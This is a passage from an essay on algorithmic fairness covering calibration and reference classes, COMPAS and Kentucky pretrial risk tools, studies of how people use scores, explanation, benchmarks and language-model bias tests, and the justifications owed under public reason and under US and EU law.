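The score is calibrated by sex but not by parenthood. A mother belongs to one group in which 60% have the outcome and to another in which 40% do, so it is unclear what her 0.6 means. Her real risk doesn't have to lie between the two figures either. If 25 of the 100 people are mothers, the table fits any number of mothers with the outcome from 5 to 15:

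| | Mothers | Women without children | Fathers | Men without children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible rate for mothers | 20% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Highest possible rate for mothers | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% |

An auditor who checked the score only for men and women as groups would approve it in both cases, even though in the top row the score makes mothers look three times as risky as they are.

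### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. To get one person's probability from statistics, someone has to choose a group to count, and different groups give different answers. One natural rule is to use the narrowest group with reliable figures, which here means mothers instead of women. But by the same rule, mothers under 30 are a better choice than all mothers, and employed mothers under 30 are better still, until the group is too small to give reliable figures.

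Hu objects that people who say calibrated scores "mean the same" have already picked a group without defending the choice. If calibration by race settled what everyone's score meant, race would have to be the right group for every person. A judge who knew a defendant's race and score would then have no reason to change his estimate because of anything else about her, such as her age or a disability, which Hu finds very hard to believe.

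One might ask for scores that are calibrated for every group, but only a perfect predictor could meet that demand:

1. Take any score between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, and any person who has it.
2. That person alone counts as a group, and either has the outcome or doesn't. The rate in this group is therefore 100% or 0%.
3. Calibration requires a rate of 60%, so the score fails for this group.
4. Only scores of exactly 0 and 1 can pass, and only if they are always right.

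A defender of calibration can object that nobody needs it for such contrived groups. Computer scientists have developed "multicalibration", which aims for calibrated scores in many overlapping groups, and these could include mothers. Hu accepts that this may make predictions more accurate, but some groups will remain miscalibrated as long as the model makes mistakes. Mothers are a better example for her argument than the group of one, because a bank may well know which of its customers have children.

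### Replies on behalf of calibration

Some defenders might say that calibration ensures only that the average woman with a score of 0.6 has the same risk as the average man with that score. Hu thinks this gives up what made calibration attractive, which was that it helped us interpret an individual's score. A mother whose risk is 20% gains little from learning that the average woman with her score has a risk of 60%.

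Hedden is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of a group they belong to. If a score of 0.6 meant a 60% risk among men but a 40% risk among women, a court that acted on the scores would seem to treat women worse because they are women. Hu replies that these figures can't establish that sex is the reason. A model may combine dozens of facts about a person, and the women with inflated scores might have them because they work part-time, as some men do. Showing that sex was responsible would require knowledge of the model and its data. This is a good reply to Hedden, but it won't persuade someone who objects to unequal burdens on women whatever the cause.

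Eva would decide in advance, on social and historical grounds, which groups matter, and require fairness only between those groups. In his example, an insurer scores drivers by credit rating alone.

| | Real risk, good rating | Real risk, bad rating |
|---|---|---|
| Young drivers | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Old drivers | 2.5% | 5% |
| Score for both ages | 5% | 10% |

The scores are not calibrated by age, but the errors cancel out because they hurt old drivers with a good rating and help those with a bad one. Eva concludes that the insurer is fair to both age groups. Hu answers that this is little comfort to an old driver with a good rating, who gets the same score as a young driver with one and a half times her risk. Whether her complaint counts depends on whether drivers should be compared by age alone, and the accident figures can't settle that.

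Hu also argues that the defender faces a dilemma. Nobody can tell whether calibration by race or sex determines what a score means unless there is a way to find the right group for each person. But if there were, a judge could use it to look up each person's probability directly and would not need calibration.

The dilemma leaves out the most common situation, in which people know some, but not all, of the groups that matter. If an auditor finds that a score overstates the risk of one race by 20 percentage points, correcting it removes a large known error, even though others remain. Hu allows for this, since she accepts that calibration could still be useful for detecting problems or have some other justification. Her argument does not refute the modest claim that a judge who knows only a defendant's race and a score calibrated by race has no reason to adjust the score for race, though few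 judges know only those two things.

### Cut-offs and labels

Many readers of risk scores never see a probability. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica called everyone who scored 5 or above "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* records that Northpointe objected to combining the medium and high bands.

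ProPublica also tried the stricter line, counting only scores of 8 and above. Among defendants with no new arrest, 16% of black and 5% of white defendants scored that high, compared with 45% and 23% at the original line. The gap fell from 21 percentage points to 11, while the ratio rose from about two to about three. Northpointe's objection therefore doesn't remove the disparity, but it affects how readers picture the people labelled "higher", because most of the black defendants whom ProPublica counted as wrongly labelled had scores in the software's medium range.

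The labels can mislead in both directions. By ProPublica's counts, 39% of the people with a "higher risk" score had no new arrest within two years, and 31% of those with a "low" score did. A doctor probably wouldn't call a 31% chance of diabetes low. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the rearrest rates for both groups are too high because, among people scored less than two years before the records ended, the reporters kept those with a new arrest but removed those without one.

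Hu's problem also appears in the Broward County figures. Among defendants labelled "high" risk, about 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. If a judge had heard that COMPAS was equally predictive for black and white defendants and took a black woman's "high" label at face value, the judge would probably have overestimated her risk.

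From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky filled in a 12-question checklist, worth up to 24 points, for each person under arrest. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Officers gave judges only the risk label over the phone, not the score.

A man with a pending case (7 points), an earlier missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug use (2) has 13 points and is labelled a moderate risk. If the officer can't verify that he has sufficient means of support, he gets another point and is labelled a high risk. A man with 6 points is also labelled a moderate risk. A judge who hears only the labels will exaggerate the difference between 13 and 14 points and miss the difference between 6 and 13.

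### How people use a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use risk scores. They trained a model on data from 47,141 American felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, about 30% of whom had missed a court date or been arrested again. The model's scores were well calibrated and about as accurate as those of COMPAS. In June 2018 they recruited people online and kept the answers of 554 who passed their checks. Each participant read descriptions of 25 defendants, including their race, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10%. Participants also saw the model's score in one of the two conditions, but not in the other, which served as a control.

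Participants earned more for more accurate estimates. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% for someone who had no violation earned a reward of 0.91.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 50% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

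Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done even better by copying it. They couldn't tell how accurate it was on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own estimates, the worse those estimates tended to be.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence by dividing how far it moved the average estimate for a defendant by how far the estimate would have moved if people had copied the score. For example, if the average estimate was 30% without the score and 37% with it, and the score was 40%, the influence was 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also gave estimates above the score 30% of the time for black defendants and 22% of the time for white defendants.

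Double counting seems to be part of the explanation. Participants raised their estimates for people with many prior arrests and convictions, although the model had already taken these into account, and black defendants had more of them on average. Race itself had no significant effect on how far participants departed from the score once the researchers controlled for such facts, but it did have a significant effect on how much the score influenced them. So people can turn a calibrated score into a biased estimate, sometimes without thinking about race.

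The participants were not judges, and their answers did not send anyone to jail. They also only had to estimate risks, while a judge has to decide what to do about them. Green and Chen (2020) consider such decisions in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Many public decisions balance lower risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty. If seeing a score makes officials give more weight to risk, their decisions can get worse even as their predictions improve. Suppose a judge used to release people whose risk he put at up to 40%, but releases only those below 30% once he sees a percentage on every file. He has become stricter, although the model's estimates are no evidence that 30% is the right limit.

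### Kentucky's recommendations

Evidence from real courts is harder to interpret. According to an American Constitution Society brief (2018), tools in Kentucky and Virginia recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants but had little effect on how many people judges jailed, and judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants, and judges in Virginia gave black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. But a study of Kentucky that Green and Chen summarise found no effect on racial disparities.

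*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a prediction from the effect of advice about what to do with it. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk labels before June 2011. A new law then recommended that they not require money bail from people labelled low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those labelled high risk. The checklist stayed the same. If judges cared only about information, the advice should have changed nothing, because it added no information to the label.

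Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, comparing low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law. Decisions to require no money became about 50% more common in the cases with a recommendation. People scoring just below the cutoff between 13 and 14 points also benefited, while those just above it did not.

However, the law also required judges to consider the labels, which some had perhaps ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After she corrected for the rest, an increase of 30–40% remained for people near the line. She also checked people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious without a label, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

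Her explanation is that the advice reduced the blame judges could face for releasing someone. A judge who releases someone may get the blame if that person commits a crime, while nobody ever learns whether a person in jail would have behaved well. If the legislature recommended release, it shares the blame. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that judges thought they ought to follow the legislature's wishes.

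Albright's result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that little changed, because the two measure different things. A person may avoid money bail at first and still end up in jail, or be asked for bail and pay it. Albright also left out offences for which the new law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Removing these minor cases from the courts could have held down the overall rate of lenient decisions even as judges became more lenient in the remaining cases.

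When the legislature set the limit, it was choosing how many people to release. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been lenient in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the law would have had to recommend release only for people with fewer than 4 points. The legislature set the limit at 14 because the state wanted fewer people in jail. Another state could have used the same checklist with a limit of 2 to make its judges harsher.

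### What an explanation leaves to its reader

People who distrust a bare score often ask for an explanation of it. Computer scientists have developed methods that identify the facts about a person that most affected a model's output, but even a complete explanation requires some choices. Kentucky's checklist is a convenient test, because there is nothing hidden about how it works. Take the man with 14 points and ask why he is a high risk. The answer depends on the person he is compared with:

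- Compared with someone who has no points, his pending case accounts for half of his score.
- Compared with someone whose only points come from a pending case, the pending case accounts for none of the difference.
- Compared with someone who has 13 points because he could prove his means of support, the whole difference is that missing proof.

All three statements are true. Researchers call the point of comparison a baseline, and which baseline is useful depends on what the person asking wants to do. The defendant's lawyer needs the last comparison, since she may be able to find a payslip. A legislator reviewing the checklist may care more about why a pending case is worth seven points.

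The right level of precision also varies. "Mostly his record" is a fair summary for a busy official, because the pending case, the missed court date and the conviction account for 11 of the 14 points. But it leaves out the point that moved him from moderate to high.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that people judge an explanation by social and ethical values as well as by its truth. Her example is Nora, whose job application a company rejects on a model's advice. Most explanation methods would show her which of her features led to the rejection, or show her a similar, successful candidate who had stayed longer in his previous jobs. Kasirzadeh wants explanations to cover the model's design as well, including who was in the training data, how the company turned applicants into numbers and what it trained the model to optimise. If Nora has overcome great difficulties,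 and people think this should count in hiring, an explanation that refers only to four measured features will not satisfy them, even if it describes the model accurately.

Explanations are only partly a matter of perspective. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss the field that tries to work out the internal steps of neural networks. They argue that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. It is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not just its outputs, match the model's on a given set of data. For example, one program could add up Kentucky's points, and another could get the same answer from a table of every possible combination. An explanation in terms of adding would be faithful only to the first program.

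Whether an explanation's steps match the model's does not depend on anyone's politics. But someone has to choose the data and decide how close the match must be, and an explanation that works for typical defendants may fail for unusual ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to understand networks for their own sake and treat particular uses as secondary, so their view is compatible with Kasirzadeh's. The explanation "The model rejected Nora because she is a woman" could be perfectly faithful, and it would be a reason to stop using the model.

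### What a test result supports

Readers also add assumptions when they use a model's test results to make a claim about the world. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) examines this step for benchmarks, which are shared tests that rank models by how well they predict the same data. A benchmark result alone supports a conclusion about similar data, provided that the test cases are numerous, randomly drawn and new to the model. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions, which should be stated and checked.

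In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. They used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. The organisers received 160 submissions and scored them on a scale where 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant doing no better than always guessing the average. The best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent or carer had been laid off. A score of 0.19 means that the best model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was still 90% of the error from guessing the average.

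One could conclude that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka break this conclusion into steps and check the evidence for each:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The results hold for similar families | Strong, because the final answers were not public. Which model came first was partly luck, but all of them did poorly |
| They hold for other tests | Mixed. A later study of people in their 40s reached 0.53 for hourly wages |
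| They hold for life outcomes in general | Doubtful, since the study focused on poorer urban families and adolescence is a volatile age |
| No model could have done better | Weak. The data had 12,942 features, about three for every family |

Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families to find out why some predictions had failed. One girl had better grades than expected because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, and the survey had not asked about such support. Other causes arose after the last survey interview, so no survey could have recorded them in time. Better questions might prevent errors like the one about the girl's grades, but they would not prevent errors caused by later events.

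Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that, with the data governments typically have, predictions of many life outcomes will probably be better than chance but still poor, especially for young and marginalised people. Inductive risk matters here too. Officials might give up on useful programmes if they wrongly believed that lives were unpredictable, or waste money and deny help to people who need it if they wrongly believed that lives were predictable.

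Even the narrower conclusion isn't enough to decide whether a city should use such a model. Freiesleben and Zezulka add three conditions for that decision: the rule for acting on predictions should serve its goal, treat subgroups fairly and have no bad side effects on the wider system. A poor model might be good enough for offering free tutoring but not for taking children into care.

Sometimes a test supports a ranking but not the scores themselves. When researchers rebuilt the test set of the ImageNet contest, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept the same ranking. A company could use the original results to choose between two models, but it would be rash to promise customers the same accuracy.

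### Bias in language models

Language models make these problems harder because the same model may write a poem, explain a law and comment on a job application. Researchers use benchmarks to decide whether such models have general capabilities, such as legal reasoning or a stable sense of morality. Freiesleben and Zezulka think these tests can be useful but need a theory of the capability, since a test may miss part of it or measure something else. "Bias" needs at least as much explanation. Researchers often test for it by changing the group in a question, for example from a man to a woman, and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the reader still has to decide whether it should have.

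*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that models should sometimes treat groups differently. The American military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about their obligations is wrong. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of questions, and the correct answers differ between men and women in 40 of them. A model that always gives both the same answer will get at least one question wrong in each of those 40 pairs.

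| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different answers | 0 | 50 |
| Differences it should make, out of 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Differences it should not make, out of 60 | 0 | 14 |

A tester who counted every difference as bias would give Model 1 a perfect result, although it misses every distinction that the law makes. Model 2 makes most of those distinctions, but also 14 that it shouldn't. Which model is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, much as with false positives and false negatives.

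Wang and colleagues wrote about 16,000 questions of this general kind and tested ten models on them. They found that methods for reducing bias can make a model worse at recognising differences that matter. They also separate questions of fact from questions of value. The question about the draft is one of fact, so a lawyer could correct the answer key. Their example of a question of value is whether calling Muslims terrorists is more harmful than calling girls terrorists. They think it may be, and many people would agree, but a model whose answer differed from the key would be departing from a moral view about harm. A third kind of test measures associations, such as whether a model links nurses with women. It can detect the link but doesn't show whether it does harm in a particular use.

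Anthis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that each of the main technical approaches to fairness, including the group criteria, either doesn't extend to general-purpose models or is impractical for them. Demographic parity, for example, requires a favourable decision, and it is unclear what that would be when a model writes a poem. There are also many groups to compare. Five characteristics with four values each define 1,024 groups, and checking 100 uses for every group would take more than 100,000 measurements.

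Anthis and colleagues argue that a model with no fixed task or population often has no well-defined rate to equalise, or that there is no practical way to measure all the rates that matter. Their title recalls the theorems of 2016, but those concern conflicts between criteria. They recommend testing models in particular contexts. A bank that uses a language model to sort loan applications has applicants, decisions and repayment records, so it can calculate every rate in the invented lender's table. But the bank would learn very little from those rates about how the same model advises a teenager on choosing a career.

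## Who may choose, and what justification do they owe?

A bank that has calculated every rate in the lender's table still has to decide which of them matter, and a customer it turns down can ask why it decided as it did. Banks often explain the model's output instead, for example by telling her that she scored 0.6 because she changed jobs twice last year and paid a bill late. To justify using the model, the bank has to explain why it refuses people who score above 0.5, and why it accepts a model that wrongly refuses reliable people in her group four times as often as in another.

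An organisation can explain a decision without being able to justify it, as it would if its model rejected Nora because she is a woman. People can also justify using something they cannot fully explain. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work, and could justify this with trials in which patients taking them did better.

### Reasons that other people could accept

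In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) treats one party as accountable to another if it must justify its conduct to the other and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. In his example, a bank's software refuses a loan and the customer demands a justification. The bank explains where its data came from, how often the model is wrong, why the threshold is reasonable and what it did to prevent discrimination. The customer can accept or reject this justification, and if she rejects it, the bank may have to decide again.

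The last step, judging whether the justification is good enough, is the hardest because the answer depends on whose standards apply. A bank that applies its own standards can approve its own choice, while applying the customer's standards would let anyone who distrusts statistics veto a careful and accurate model.

Binns's solution is public reason, an idea that goes back to Rousseau and Kant and that Rawls revived. It requires the rules people impose on each other to rest on grounds that all reasonable people could share, despite their disagreements about religion, morality and much else. In an example Binns takes from the philosopher David Estlund, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, even if the Pope could communicate directly with God. A bank would likewise have to defend its model with widely shared principles, such as equality of opportunity, and with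 well-established facts. If the bank can say only that a neural network produced the answer, Binns thinks we may decide that it has failed to justify its decision.

Public reason also constrains the people who complain. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes this bias from its data before training a model. A tenant of the favoured religion now finds it harder to get a flat. He has lost something, but he can't state his complaint in terms that others have reason to accept.

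Binns argues that justifying a model is still useful where a democratic parliament has already passed laws against discrimination. He says that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that a company may not notice it is breaking the law until it has to explain what its model is for.

The German philosopher Rainer Forst holds that everyone has an equal right to a justification of the rules others impose on them. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege he denies to others, and general, so that they hold for everyone affected. A county that detains people before trial therefore owes reasons to the defendant who would have committed no crime if released. Telling him that crime fell by a tenth is not enough unless the county can also explain why he should bear the burden. But the neighbour who fears an attack has the same right to a justification,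 so Forst's principle doesn't automatically favour the defendant.

Public reason does not pick a fairness criterion. It would exclude some criteria, and many bad reasons for good ones, but several criteria would probably remain. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute, for example, could offer their premises as public reasons, since neither premise depends on a religion or a private doctrine. Binns leaves the content of the shared principles to reflection among equal citizens, and expects them to keep disagreeing about it.

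Each fairness criterion leaves different people worse off, unlike the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Those people may accept a result they dislike if they have reason to accept the process behind it, so it matters who chooses the criterion.

### Disclosing values

A more modest proposal is to let developers choose, provided they disclose the values behind their choices. People could then avoid a model whose values they reject, or press for changes.

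The people affected may be unable to use what the developers disclose. For example, the designers of the model that predicted health costs in place of health needs could have sincerely written that they wanted to help the sickest patients and used costs because the records were plentiful. No patient could have worked out from this that black patients would have to be sicker than white ones to get a place. The designers may not have known it themselves. Disclosing this effect would have given patients the information they needed, but someone would have had to measure it first.

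Words for values can also mean different things to different people. A developer who writes "we value equality of opportunity" may mean only equal detection rates, while an applicant from a bad school may expect allowances for her schooling. A disclosure is more useful if it covers who is likely to gain or lose, and by how much, before it describes anyone's motives.

### What surveys can settle

If people should be able to accept the fairness criterion that governs them, one could ask them which criterion they prefer. Researchers have done this in online experiments, and the results vary with the question asked.

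*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena et al., 2019) asked people how a lender should divide money between applicants with different repayment rates. Of three definitions of fairness, they tended to prefer the one that divides the money in proportion to those rates. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019), people compared algorithms that predicted crime or skin cancer. Demographic parity fitted their answers best, even after the researchers had explained the alternatives. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison et al., 2020), 502 online workers compared two models for bail decisions, each of which equalised one property at the expense of another. They tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but on every trade-off a sizeable minority strongly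 held the opposite preference.

The three experiments each produced a different favourite. They offered different choices in different settings, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but it is hard to tell from them what the public as a whole wants from a lender or a court.

Researchers can also use surveys to measure how bad people think each mistake is. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short detention does grave harm, that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The question is clever because respondents imagine both harms happening to themselves, but a judge still has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

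Suppose a better survey found 90% of the public in favour of equal precision. A defendant made worse off by that criterion could still ask for a justification. "Most people prefer it" is a weak one when the majority seldom face arrest and the person most exposed to a bad criterion may belong to the other 10%.

Agreement on a fairness criterion still matters, because it shows which reasons people understand and makes a policy more likely to last. If argument has left two defensible criteria, choosing the more popular one seems reasonable. But this only breaks a tie, and someone first has to rule out the other criteria by argument.

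### Nine employees at Kiva

Organisations more often consult a system's stakeholders. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues consulted stakeholders at Kiva, an American non-profit through which 2.1 million people have lent small sums to borrowers in 79 countries. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it affects which borrowers get funded.

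Nine employees from five departments attended three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025. They had to design fair search results for a new lender and fair emails to an existing one, and to choose the three factors that mattered most.

Error rates would not show much of what they raised. One thought that a large, clear photo of a smiling face would attract lenders, which is unfair to borrowers with worse photos. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls. A third asked how far Kiva should "play God" by telling lenders which loans deserve support. Personalised recommendations might narrow what lenders see, but they might also keep people lending and so help more borrowers overall.

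Each group agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many lenders Kiva converts into regular users and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. No group could combine its indicators into an overall assessment, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One participant proposed starting with some weights and experimenting.

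The result also depends on who took part, and only employees did. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, and reaching borrowers around the world would have raised practical and ethical problems. Local lending partners were absent too. One of the employees' favourite indicators of fairness was returning lenders, perhaps partly because any platform benefits when lenders return. Someone whose loan expired unfunded might have chosen differently. The employees argued that more lending means more funded borrowers. Kiva could test that claim, but even if it is true, the extra money might not reach the borrowers who need it most.

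Employees know things that a survey panel doesn't, such as how photographs affect lenders. This makes them good at finding harms, but it doesn't give them the authority to accept those harms on a borrower's behalf, and Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues don't suggest that it does. The researchers hope the indicators will give departments with different loyalties a shared basis for discussion, whether or not they agree.

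### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Legislators have the authority to choose, at least for the people who can vote them out. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passes in aptitude tests for certain jobs. This kept out far more black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements had much to do with the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

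A disparate impact case about hiring goes roughly like this:

1. The applicant shows that a practice selects her group at a markedly lower rate. The four-fifths rule is one guide to what counts.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win if there is an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

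Unequal selection rates therefore oblige the employer to give a reason, but they are not illegal in themselves. The last step tests whether the reason is good enough. An employer would struggle to defend a model that was wrong about half the minority if an equally accurate one would have served both groups well and reduced the gap in hiring.

The ban on disparate treatment limits what an employer may do about a disparity. For example, an employer can't set a lower pass mark for one race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few black candidates had done well. Looking for a better test is legally safer than adjusting the old test's results by race, so some ways to equalise error rates are risky even for an employer with good moral reasons.

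In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end the federal government's use of disparate impact as far as the law allows. It told enforcement bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission, to review pending cases that relied on the doctrine. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An order can't repeal a statute, so a rejected applicant may still sue, but the government is less likely to help her. This matters especially for predictive models, because they can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and an individual applicant rarely sees the figures she would need to prove it.

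The order's main argument is that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The claim about presumption describes only the opening step of a case. The claim about pressure is plausible, because a nervous employer may quietly adjust its hiring before anyone can ask for its reasons. The legal disagreement also rests on a moral one. Supporters of the order think an employer treats people fairly if it applies the same rule to everyone, while defenders of the doctrine think it also owes the people it excludes a good reason for the rule.

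### What Colorado repealed

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone sued. It required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state was due to enforce it from June 2026, but in April a federal court blocked enforcement pending a legal challenge. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

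The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and doesn't require anyone to test for it. It relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, under which discriminatory decisions remain illegal. The developer of a model and the company that uses it may both be liable under those laws, each according to its share of the fault. Neither can avoid liability by blaming the software or by showing that it complied with the new act, and a contract that makes one pay for the other's discrimination is generally void.

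What the act mainly provides is information. A borrower whom a lender refuses on a model's advice would be in this position:

| What she may want | What the act gives her |
|---|---|
| To know that the lender used a model | A notice beforehand and, within 30 days of the refusal, a plain-language description of the decision and the model's role |
| To know what the model used | On request, its name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data |
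| To correct mistakes | A way to correct facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| To have a person look again | A review, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| To know how often the model is wrong about people like her | Nothing |
| To know why the lender chose its threshold or fairness criterion | Nothing |

The review is the most valuable of these rights. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not simply defer to the model. A poor but reliable borrower would get another chance to show that she is reliable. But the reviewer looks only at her case, so even if he finds that the model was wrong about her, the rule that makes it wrong about many people like her stays in place.

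The duties to explain and review also apply only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal. If a welfare office investigated an honest applicant because of a model's output and she eventually got her money, the office might owe her no explanation. Criminal justice isn't a covered area, so the act probably wouldn't help a defendant with a COMPAS score.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own requirements, and usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

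The attorney general must also write detailed rules by 1 January. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final version and for a published estimate of the costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

California's new rules start on the same day. They apply only where software substantially replaces human decisions, while Colorado's apply where the output materially influences one (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Where California's rules apply, people can learn more, including the specific output about them and how the company used it. Companies must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, with some exceptions. Most of these requirements still concern how a decision came about.

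### What the EU demands and leaves open

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring a justification in advance. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. They must also document their main design choices, including the rationale and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises, any trade-offs, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. Public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score people's credit, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system.

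However, the Act doesn't name a fairness criterion or state how large a disparity is acceptable. A developer could satisfy this part of the Act by documenting either equal false positive rates or predictive parity. There is a good case for leaving this open, since a criterion that suits bail decisions may be harmful in diabetes screening. But this leaves the choice to the developer, and although the Act requires a rationale, it doesn't specify what makes one good.

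The rationale also goes mainly to regulators. A person significantly affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she has no general right to read why the developers thought one disparity mattered more than another.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A company that may choose any criterion can wait to choose until it has seen the results. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff call this fairness hacking, by analogy with "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until something looks significant. A company can keep the groups fixed and search for a criterion that its model passes, or keep the criterion and change the groups. The invented lender could keep its groups and report only that 60% of its flags are right in each, leaving out the false positive rates of 40% and 10%.

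A company could easily find a fairness test that its model passes. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent. With five criteria to choose from, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the company can also group people in four different ways, it has 20 tests, and the chance rises to 99.9%. Real criteria overlap, so the chances would usually be lower, but a company that reports one pass out of 20 tests has still given very little evidence that its model is fair.

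A team that likes its model can sincerely justify whichever common fairness criterion the model passes, because there are respectable arguments for all of them. It helps to ask whether the team would have given the same reason if the model had failed that criterion. The question is easier to answer if the team wrote down the criterion and its reasons for choosing it before testing.

Narayanan cites a 1959 essay in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract. He thought they discover how much they care about freedom or security by choosing between actual policies that offer different amounts of each. This is a serious argument against committing to a fairness criterion too early. If Lindblom is right, a hospital that commits to demographic parity before seeing any figures may find it has promised to give patients a drug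 that harms them.

The hospital can avoid this without giving itself a free choice. It can write down its first criterion and reasons, check the consequences on part of the data, and change the criterion if they are bad. It must record what it changed and why, so that patients can read about the change and challenge it. It should then test the final version on data that nobody has yet examined.

### Is this politics in disguise?

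Narayanan thinks that fairness criteria attracted people partly because they offered a "back door for values". Americans disagree bitterly about redistribution, but when researchers describe it as removing bias from a model, it can seem like a technical matter for experts, or like merely enforcing existing law. He considers this an illusion because someone still has to decide how strong the correction should be.

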